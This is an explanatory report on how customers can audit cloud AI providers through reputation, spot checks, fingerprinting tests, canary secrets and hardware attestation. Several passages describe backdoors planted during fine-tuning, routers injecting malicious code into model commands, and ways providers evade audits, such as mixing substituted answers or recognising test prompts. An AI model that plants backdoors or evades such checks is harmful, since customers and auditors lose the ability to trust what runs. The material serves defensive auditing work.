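# Holding Untrusted Compute and Fine-Tuning Providers Accountable: Reputation, Attestation and Contracts

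## What can an outside provider do wrong, and what makes honesty pay?

Most users of large AI models run them on machines that belong to somebody else. A current model needs more hardware than most organisations own, and the makers of many leading models do not release them. So a customer sends its data to a provider (the party that runs the model, trains it or rents out the machines) and gets a result back. The customer can judge whether the result looks right, but it cannot see which model produced it, how much computing went into it or who kept a copy of the data.

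Customers can hold a provider to its agreements through reputation, technical evidence and contracts. A provider that gets a bad reputation loses business. Technical evidence, from statements signed by the hardware to mathematical checks of the computation, shows whether the provider did the work as agreed. Contracts set financial penalties for misconduct, which either a court or software collects.

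### What the customer buys and what it can see

The simplest purchase is a rented machine. The customer pays by the hour for a server with GPUs (the processors on which AI models run), installs its own software and starts jobs. It can see what its programs output, but not what the owner does beneath them. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hardware can read the memory that holds the customer's data and model.

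With hosted inference, the provider also runs the trained model. The customer sends a prompt through an API, an interface for requests between programs, and receives text. The reply also includes a model name and a count of tokens, the words and word fragments providers bill for, but the provider fills in both. Some APIs add log probabilities, the model's scores for how likely each token was, which give an outside tester more to compare. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers as of March 2025. Four returned no log probabilities, and two returned them for a single token only.

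In principle, users can avoid relying on an outside provider by running an openly published model, since anyone may download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but the hardware required is an obstacle. According to the official guide cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the smallest installation of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs 16 data-centre GPUs to handle long inputs.

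The third arrangement is fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples and chooses settings, such as the number of passes over the examples, and the provider uses them to train an existing model further. If the model is proprietary, the customer never receives the weights, only a name for calling the fine-tuned model. The provider then also serves the model, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a provider may train faithfully but misbehave when it serves, or the reverse.

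Many customers reach providers through a third party, a router that forwards each request to one of several providers. Routers read everything in plain text, and *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no provider cryptographically protects messages against changes in transit.

### The wrongs and the gain from each

**Model substitution** means serving a cheaper, smaller or altered model under the name of the one the customer pays for. A provider can profit by charging the price of a large model while running a small one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for substitution in "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. They used a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, on 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one service),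 and 11 failed. One service charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a free model small enough to run on a single GPU. The match is statistical, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as proof of which model ran or what the operator intended. They found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, though they could have missed a weak one with only 24 endpoints.

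Heavy **quantisation** is a milder form of the same saving. Model weights commonly take up 16 bits each, and quantisation rounds them to 8, 4 or fewer. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35, so it needs fewer GPUs and often answers faster. An extreme case is QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which fits on one server with eight GPUs. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill about five such servers. Rounding changes the model's answers by an amount that depends on the method and the task. A provider does wrong when it serves a lower precision than it promised, but low precision is not wrong in itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the download page for another model in the Kimi series, gives 4 bits as the native format, so a provider that serves that model at 4 bits delivers what the maker released.

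*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists further ways to save on computing: skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, reducing the model's reasoning effort, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. A provider can take such shortcuts without changing which model it runs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services they examined, yet its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 84% on the official API to about 37%. They suspect the services had reduced or switched off its reasoning, but could not confirm it.

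A provider can **overbill** without changing the answer. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens but the provider reports four, which doubles the price of the word. Economists call this moral hazard, because one party chooses actions that the other pays for and cannot observe. Reasoning models make it worse because customers pay for long hidden reasoning and often see at most a summary of it (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Token Inflation*). A provider can also bill for computing that it performed but the customer did not need. Some services let a model attempt a question several times and take the most common answer, and *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can add unnecessary attempts that even the most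 powerful statistical audit cannot reliably detect.

The fine-tuning counterpart of substitution is **skipped or shortened training**. Jin and colleagues imagine a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000. The provider does a sixth of the work for the full price, and the model may still pass a rough test. The provider may also start from a weaker base model than agreed.

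**Altering training data** or planting a **backdoor** (hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger) gives someone control over what the customer's model later does, but saves the provider nothing. The beneficiary may be a single malicious employee or an outsider who pays for that control. The gain does not depend on the price of the training job, which is important for deterrence.

The last wrong is **keeping or leaking data**. Prompts and training sets contain source code, passwords, medical records and business plans. A provider can train its own models on them or sell them, or may keep logs to make faults easier to find. Many providers promise zero data retention (ZDR), which means not storing prompts and answers after serving a request, but a customer cannot check that no copy exists. Whoever reads the traffic can sometimes change it too. Help Net Security's *Command integrity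 breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that in the router study by Liu and colleagues, 1 of 28 paid routers and 8 of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into the commands that models send to a customer's software.

### Dishonesty, negligence and intrusion

Bad work harms the customer equally whatever its cause, but the cause determines what a penalty can achieve. Wu and colleagues rank deviations in hosted inference from least to most adversarial. In the mildest case, an honest provider runs the right weights with different software or settings. The next are unannounced quantisation, a pool of machines that occasionally sends a request to an altered configuration, and deliberate substitution. In the most adversarial case, a provider tries to recognise test questions and uses the genuine model only for those. No one can tell from the text of the answers alone which component changed or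 whether the change was deliberate.

Honest faults are common enough to make cheating harder to identify. Three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and in the worst hour 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or load. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three product changes and said the API was unaffected. Both accounts are plausible and detailed, but both come from Anthropic, whose own conduct was in question. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes widespread differences between the official Kimi API and third-party hosts, and attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported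 to wrong settings.

Some breaches may be well meant or unintended. A provider under heavy load may send requests to a less busy variant of the model. Cai and colleagues consider this possibly benign in intent, but still a breach of what the customer bought. A provider can also break a promise of confidentiality unintentionally. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how intruders stole customers' prompts from three hacked providers.

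Penalties most directly deter deliberate cheating. They also discourage carelessness and weak security, because a provider that is penalized for its failures has a reason to spend money on testing and protection. But no penalty eliminates honest mistakes, so a customer who treats every deviation as fraud will punish honest providers as well as dishonest ones.

### Hash commitments and spot checks

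To check work after the fact, a customer must prevent the provider from rewriting its records once the provider knows which ones will be checked. Hash commitments do this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. As the provider works, it sends the customer hashes of its intermediate results. These hashes take up almost no space and do not reveal the model's weights. Later the customer, or a checker both sides trust, asks for one of the results, hashes it and compares the hash with the one the provider sent earlier.

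A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the data since the commitment, but a provider can commit to invented numbers. The checker therefore also repeats the step in question, using the committed input, and compares the result with the committed output. Jin and colleagues explain why this works even though the provider makes the fingerprints itself. Each step's output is the next step's input, so an invented value would also have to fit the steps around it. The chain starts from two things the provider could not adjust for this customer: the customer's own data and a base-model fingerprint that the provider published before the contract.

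Repeating every step would cost about as much as the original job, so customers make spot checks, on a random sample of the work chosen after the provider has committed to all of it. Suppose that *k* parts of the work are bad and that the customer checks a fraction *s* of all parts. Each bad part escapes with probability 1 − *s*, and all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *s*)^*k*. Hence

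probability of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Jin and colleagues consider a job with 1,000 parts, 100 of them bad. A customer who checks a 1% sample, or ten parts, has about a 65% chance of catching the provider. If only ten parts are bad, the chance falls to just under 10%, and if only one is bad, it falls to 1%.

If a tenth of the parts of a job are bad, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. About the same number is enough whether the job has a thousand parts or a million, so spot checks remain practical on very large jobs. This calculation assumes that checking a bad part always reveals the fault. It also fails if the provider can guess in advance which parts will be checked, because it will then do those parts properly.

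### When cheating does not pay

A provider that cares only about money compares what it gains by cheating with what it can expect to lose. Cheating does not pay when

gain ≤ probability of detection × loss that follows detection.

If a shortcut saves $100 and the customer notices it one time in twenty, the loss has to be at least $2,000.

The spot-check formula makes this more precise. Suppose again that a job has 1,000 parts. Each skipped part saves the provider $1, the customer checks 1% of the parts, and detection costs the provider $1,100.

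| Parts skipped | Gain | Probability of detection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1% | $11 |
| 10 | $10 | 10% | $105 |
| 100 | $100 | 63% | $697 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | nearly 100% | $1,100 |

Cheating loses money in every row. The provider's gain grows in proportion to the parts it skips, but the probability of detection rises fastest over the first few, so a loss large enough to deter skipping everything also deters skipping a little. For cheats that save computing, a light check and a loss slightly above the total possible saving are therefore enough. They are not enough for a backdoor that touches one part and is worth $10,000 to whoever ordered it. The expected loss is still $11, and at the same rate of checking, the loss if caught would have to reach $1 million to deter it. The customer does better to check more, and to check the places where such tampering has to enter.

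Spot checks, hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs raise the probability of detection in this condition, and some of them produce evidence that convinces third parties as well as the customer. The loss comes from future profits if the provider's reputation suffers, from refunds and damages under a contract, or from a deposit that the provider handed over in advance. Neither the probability nor the loss can fully replace the other. A large deposit does not deter overbilling that no audit can detect, and perfect proof achieves little against a provider with nothing to lose. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time they published. They compare this trade to a market for lemons, where buyers cannot tell good from bad and so will not pay extra for quality, which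 drives honest sellers out.

False alarms raise the loss needed to deter cheating. If a check sometimes flags honest jobs, honest providers also risk the penalty, so deterrence depends on how much more likely the check is to flag a cheat than an honest job. A check with a 5% chance of catching a cheat requires a loss of 20 times the gain from cheating, or 25 times if it also flags 1% of honest jobs.

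A customer can sometimes reduce what a provider gains by cheating. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider has no incentive to misreport how a text breaks into tokens if the price depends on the number of characters, which the customer can count. Such pricing requires no detection or penalty, but it does not help with hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot count characters it does not see.

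## How much can a customer learn by testing the service from outside?

A customer with only an ordinary account can test the service by choosing questions and studying the replies. These tests are inexpensive, and most don't need the provider's permission. Comparing answers can show whether the promised model is running, and planting secrets in prompts can show whether someone else has read the prompts.

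### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer can learn little from a single answer, because a language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so two runs of the same model rarely produce the same text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

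This requires a measure of how alike two answers are. Cai and colleagues, who repeated the test, counted the positions at which both answers have the same token. The tester averages this likeness over pairs of answers from the provider, over pairs from the trusted copy, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines the three averages:

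MMD² = likeness within the provider's answers + likeness within the trusted answers − 2 × likeness of mixed pairs.

If one model produced both sets, mixed pairs are about as similar as pairs from the same set, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the trusted copy answers a one-word question with "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the provider's model gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.58, two from the provider's model with probability 0.50, and a mixed pair with probability 0.50. MMD² is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

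Chance alone also produces small differences. To allow for this, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the statistic, typically repeating the split and calculation a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two models differ. With this threshold, an honest provider fails about one test in twenty.

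Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had published. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) calls this result the central evidence behind later work on auditing. The test showed that deviations were common but did not establish why they occurred.

### Small changes and occasional cheating

Cai and colleagues then asked how well a dishonest provider could avoid detection by serving a quantised copy of the model, randomly mixing in answers from a substitute model, or recognising test questions and using the right model only for those.

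Most tests that use only text failed to detect quantisation to 8 bits. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to recognise models by their style. These classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell four models from their 8-bit copies. Its accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

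Asking the model what it is did not help either. Models usually gave the name of their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or precision produced a reliable answer. A hidden instruction from the provider could also make one model identify itself as another.

Quantising Llama 3 70B to 8 bits hardly changed its exam scores. The original scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. A customer who runs an exam once cannot use differences this small to show that a provider is serving the 8-bit copy. The scores also suggest that light quantisation does little harm to many customers. Published exams fail completely if the provider recognises the questions.

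The equality test does not depend on famous questions, but it can only detect a large enough difference between models. Cai and colleagues ran it with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in several languages and answers of up to 50 tokens. For smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, its false-alarm rate for an honest provider. It did better on larger models, but when the provider used the 8-bit copy for only a fifth of the answers, detection fell to about the false-alarm rate.

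The formula shows why mixing works so well. If a provider substitutes only a fraction *f* of its answers, MMD² is *f*² times what it would be if the provider substituted all of them. In the red and blue example, a provider that substitutes a fifth of its answers keeps a fifth of its saving but reduces MMD² from 0.08 to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth. A customer can compensate by collecting many more answers, but the test then loses much of its appeal as a cheap check.

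Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find this way. Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors cannot be detected by anyone who can only query the model.

### Why exact numbers do not match

Comparing log probabilities seems to avoid the randomness of sampled text. The same weights and prompt should give every token the same score, so the customer could run a trusted copy of the model and compare its scores with the provider's.

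In practice, the numbers differ slightly because computers round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. A GPU performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the GPU is handling at the same time.

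Cai and colleagues compared log probabilities from two generations of Nvidia GPUs and two common programs for running models. Even under these controlled conditions, the log probabilities of the first tokens varied. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then change too. Cai and colleagues also sent 100 prompts to commercial services, with the model set to always choose the most likely token. The outputs never exactly matched those of their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

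A customer must therefore tolerate some difference, and a provider can hide a small change within that tolerance. Cai and colleagues rate log probabilities as the strongest evidence that software alone can give, and find them sensitive even to quantisation, but conclude that they are not accurate enough for a determined adversary. The comparison also requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it for proprietary models, and a provider can prevent it by no longer returning log probabilities.

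### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A newer method uses less text and needs no log probabilities. A language model asked for a random number between 1 and 100 gives some numbers far more often than others. In Bruckner's measurements, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner used ten such requests, including requests for a colour, an animal, a city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The 40 distributions of answers form the model's fingerprint.

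He collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a large router, for $34.44. He compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A tester accepts the provider's claim if the distance to a trusted fingerprint is below a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more impostors but also rejects more genuine models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the test accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine models.

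| Requests used (of 40) | Approximate number of queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 queries costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, but even the best error rate in the table is too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the full test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 of the 950 honest ones. The test is more useful for deciding which endpoints to examine more closely.

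These rates also come from favourable conditions. Bruckner's genuine pairs were two halves of the answers he had collected for the same model. When he instead compared deployments of one model at different providers, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than a pair of different models fell from 97% to 88%. Ten of the 34 cross-provider pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. The typical distance was 0.140 between two samples of one model and 0.463 between different models. Some of the ten may be substitutions, but even GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure cloud were 0.392 apart. The impostors in the trials were all different models, so the table does not show how often the method would catch a quantised copy of the right one.

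The fingerprint is most persuasive when it reveals an unexpected match. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own proprietary model, but the model's fingerprint was only 0.141 from that of an openly published Qwen model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent.

Bruckner designed the method to detect providers that substitute a model without inspecting the traffic. He proposes to keep rewording the questions in case a provider looks for known test prompts, but he has not yet tested whether rewording leaves the fingerprint intact. He also argues that a provider able to imitate the right model on any everyday question would in practice be running that model. This argument is convincing for questions in general, but less so for requests for random numbers and colours, which a provider might recognise as a group. His experiments do not cover random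 mixing, the evasion that worked well against the equality test.

Fingerprints also go out of date when the developer updates the model, and the customer then needs a new one from a trusted source. The method does not cover models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, because the visible word then depends on the long reasoning before it.

### Tests that need the provider's help

An outside auditor can get a stronger signal if the provider agrees to include one in the service's output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a system for services that show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each model, then trains a small addition to the model that makes those tokens slightly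 more frequent in its summaries. The lists overlap little, so a summary can indicate which model wrote it.

During operation, the auditor sees only the name of the claimed model and the published summary. It counts the tokens in the summary that are on the model's secret list and compares the count with a range established from earlier summaries. The check needs only one summary, whereas a fingerprint takes a hundred or more queries. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that the method reliably detects changes in model family or size, with few false alarms and little effect on the quality of the answers.

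This works only if the provider takes part and cannot extract the secret list or the trained addition, which are generous assumptions. SUMMARK treats a model and its quantised copy as the same model, so it checks for reduced precision only through a separate diagnostic. The main design allows for light editing of the summary, but the signal weakens when another model rewrites the text completely.

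Even a perfect result applies only to the summary. A provider could generate the summary with the promised model and the answer with a cheaper one, and the auditor would not notice. Ruling this out requires a technical link between the two texts or evidence from the hardware. The method suits a company that wants to prove its honesty to a regulator or a large customer, but it is useless against an anonymous reseller that refuses to cooperate.

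### Planting secrets in prompts

None of these tests shows what happens to a prompt after it reaches the provider. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) presents the results of an experiment designed to find out. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with its own set of fake secrets as bait. Security researchers call such bait a canary.

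The most revealing bait was a working key to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The accounts were empty, so a thief could do no damage. The prompts also contained web links, host names and passwords that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). If someone later tried a key or opened a link, the researchers could look up which prompt had contained it, and where and when they had sent that prompt. A customer of an ordinary service could not trace a leaked password this way if it had also used the password elsewhere.

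Dragos found intruders at three hosting companies, none of which knew about the break-in until the researchers called. The earliest theft was in mid-July. Constantin reports that in the largest case, attackers took every request Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, because the hosts were processing them alongside the bait.

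At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag. An intruder who is already inside a host's system can copy a prompt while the machine is still working on it, so the theft does not prove that the hosts broke their promise not to retain data.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On one resale market, the seller with the lowest price receives the customer's request and can read and keep it by turning on logging. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the statements from Dragos and the companies, describes the sellers the researchers traced as apparently private individuals on home internet connections. These sellers tried, one after another, to log in to bait servers that Dragos had set up. Dragos did not name the market.

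A Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web links from more than half the prompts the team sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. Dragos did not name this laboratory either. The same digest reports that MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, later described similar behaviour in its own systems. Its security monitoring had copied links from some requests into a log and automatically opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the affected routes, deleted the links and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders.

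The findings had consequences beyond Dragos. OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). Several hosts also published statements, including Phala, which sells computing on shielded hardware (杨, *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*, 2026).

A used key is strong evidence that somebody read the prompt, far stronger than a small statistical difference between answers, but it does not always show who read it. A request sent through a router may pass through several companies, and the key identifies only the prompt and its first destination. A tester can narrow down the source only by sending separate bait directly to the suspected host or along different routes. The use of a link also does not show why it was opened, as MiniMax's account of its security scanner illustrates.

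An unused key proves even less, because a provider can store prompts and secretly train a model on them without logging in to anything, and a careful thief can keep the business plans and ignore the passwords. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and customers cannot work out from the number of leaked baited prompts how many real customers lost data. A customer can plant the same bait in its own traffic and treat any use of it as an alarm, but months without an alarm do not confirm that a provider deletes what it receives.

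## How does hardware attestation work, and what does a passed check prove?

Hardware attestation gives a customer evidence from inside the provider's machine about what software it is running. With outside tests, the customer can only infer this from what the provider sends back. The provider runs its software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner, and the hardware signs a statement of which software is running there. The customer's program checks this statement before it sends any data. This requires suitable processors and a provider that agrees to use them.

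### One attested request, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a model running on a provider's Intel server. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The provider can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its memory.

1. At the factory, the maker embeds a secret signing key in the chip, as *πCreds* (2026) explains.
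2. When the provider starts the virtual machine, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting hash is the measurement. The provider can load any software it likes, but different software gives a different measurement.
3. The hospital's program sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
4. The software in the TEE generates a pair of keys for the connection. The processor produces a report that covers the measurement, the nonce and the public key.
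5. A separate Intel program, itself inside a TEE, signs the report. The report travels there through software that the provider controls, so the processor adds a code that only it can compute. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how the signing program uses this code to detect any change on the way.
6. The hospital's program checks the signature and the chain of certificates behind it, which leads from this processor's key up to Intel's root certificate. It also checks that Intel has not revoked any of them.
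7. The program looks for its own nonce in the report, because an old report would contain a different one. It then compares the measurement with a published fingerprint of the approved software.
8. If everything matches, the program encrypts the records with the public key from the report and sends them. Only the software inside the TEE can decrypt them.

The public key ties the report to this connection. Without it, a provider could pass on a genuine report from one machine and read the records on another.

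Commercial services follow the same pattern with small differences. Google Cloud offers customers a software kit that sets up the attested connection before sending the prompt. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service in which Intel Trust Authority, an outside verification service, examines the evidence for the customer. A research prototype in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) exchanges keys before it asks for the attestation.

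A model's owner can use the same check to keep its weights secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the provider stores only encrypted weights and a separate key server holds the decryption key. The TEE sends the key server its signed report and a temporary public key. If the report passes, the server encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it to the TEE, so the provider never sees the decryption key or the unencrypted weights.

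### Adding the GPU, and what it costs

A processor's TEE alone does not protect a model, because the GPU is a separate device. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU signs a report about its own firmware and settings, then agrees on encryption keys with the processor's TEE. Neither device can read the other's private memory, so they exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer. Because the customer's evidence includes the GPU's report, the provider cannot attach an ordinary GPU without the customer noticing.

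Computation inside the GPU barely slows down. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran large matrix multiplications on an Nvidia B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs when a model needs several.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance with the protection on and off on a single server with eight B200 GPUs. In the table, long answers have 2,048 tokens and short answers have 256.

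| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| 1 GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| 4 GPUs, long answers | about 1.5% |
| 8 GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| 8 GPUs, short answers | about 14% |
| 8 GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The large slowdown on one GPU comes mostly from software written for unprotected machines. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, vLLM, a popular program for running models, issued about 185 commands for every step of text generation. This added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 and cut output speed by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The standard software in the table also left the GPU idle while each finished token was copied back, and the patch moves this wait to a separate thread.

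No patch removes the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Reading a prompt requires much more of this traffic than writing each token of the answer, so requests with short answers slow down the most. Training with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer with encryption, because 8-bit computation is faster, so the encrypted traffic takes up more of the total time.

Yin and Wang found losses of 13–27% on the B300 with standard software. In one of their tests, changing a single setting raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. They also cut the time to load a model with about 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4. Many of their results come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang at Phala, so both pairs have a commercial interest in reporting low losses, but they also published the high ones. Both pairs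 found that a well-configured service loses little, and that a provider that only turns the protection on may lose a quarter of its capacity or more.

### Which model is inside?

A passed check does not prove which model the customer is using, even if the software matches perfectly. The hardware measures the software at start-up, before the software reads the weights from disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that works with many models, and two services with the same loader would have the same measurement even if they served different models. A provider could therefore pass the check and still substitute a cheaper model.

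The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) describes a solution called Modelwrap in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Modelwrap divides the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes these hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single 32-byte hash remains. This last hash is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree, and changing any block changes the root. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, which four rounds of grouping reduce to one root.

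Tinfoil puts the root hash among the settings that the operating system receives at start-up, and the hardware includes these settings in its measurement. Whenever the serving program reads a block of weights, an operating system component called dm-verity hashes the block, recalculates the hashes above it and compares the result with the root hash. If they differ, the read fails. The start-up measurement therefore commits the machine to weights that it has not yet loaded. Checking the files only once would be weaker, because the provider controls the disk and could change them afterwards.

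For a public model, anyone can download the published weights, run Modelwrap and compare the roots. An 8-bit copy, which most of the text-based tests in the previous section missed, has a different root. The customer also needs to know the serving settings, since software can round weights after loading them. The measurement can cover these settings too. If the weights are secret, the root shows only that the model hasn't changed since the last check.

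The tree needs 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of weights, so it adds about 0.8% to storage. In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with dm-verity. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity adds no further overhead because it isn't used to answer prompts.

### Attesting to what was done

Besides knowing which program ran, a fine-tuning customer wants evidence that the provider trained the right model on the right data. PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues built on TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU, produces signed statements about an operation's inputs and outputs, a technique called property attestation. For fine-tuning, the software in the TEE hashes the base model, the training data, the settings and the finished model, and the signed report links these hashes. The customer can compare the first three with hashes it already knows, without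 needing to see the finished weights. A second report can link the finished model to a particular answer, so the customer can trace that answer back to the training data.

Large datasets cause a difficulty because they stay on the provider's disk, where the provider can alter them during training. The TEE therefore has to hash each record at the moment of use. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead converts each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiplies these numbers:

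fingerprint = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record *n*, *n*) mod *q*,

where h is the hash function and *q* is a prime number 2,048 bits long. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if the provider alters, omits or repeats a record. Including the position reveals a provider that swaps two records.

The times below are for Llama 3.1 8B, except for the full training run, which used the much smaller GPT-2. When an operation used a dataset, the records stayed on disk. Both columns show times on protected machines, so the extra time is in addition to the slowdown from the TEE itself.

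| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 258.1 min | 261.7 min |
| Full training (GPT-2) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min |
| Quantisation | 774 s | 813 s |
| Multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Chat session test | 227 s | 256 s |
| Single-question test | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |

Across three models, property attestation took at most 2.3% of the total fine-tuning time. Proving the answer to each question separately is slow because hashing the model takes about 27 seconds, even for a single question. Producing the signed reports takes only about a second. Attesting dataset preparation is also slow, with hashing taking about 40% of the total time, but the provider can reuse the result. The overhead is small enough to make property attestation practical for the long jobs that fine-tuning customers pay for.

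*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI chips an additional processor that could certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a compute limit.

### Checking software that stays secret

If software is open, the customer can build it from source and compute the expected measurement. If it is proprietary, the customer has to accept the expected measurement from the developer, and a match shows only that the running software has that measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes replacing trust in the developer with two programs that anyone can inspect, each running in its own TEE.

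The first program compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the compiled software. The second runs security tests on the source and signs a statement linking the same hash to the results. The customer checks that both statements contain the same source hash and that the measurement matches that of the software now running. If both checks pass, the running software was compiled from the tested source code, and the customer has seen neither the source nor the compiled software.

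Secret weights don't need to be compiled, so the audit program tests the model directly and signs its scores together with a hash of the weights. The serving software, whose code is public, then reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. A customer could match the two hashes to learn that the private model answering its prompts achieved a certain score for resisting malicious instructions.

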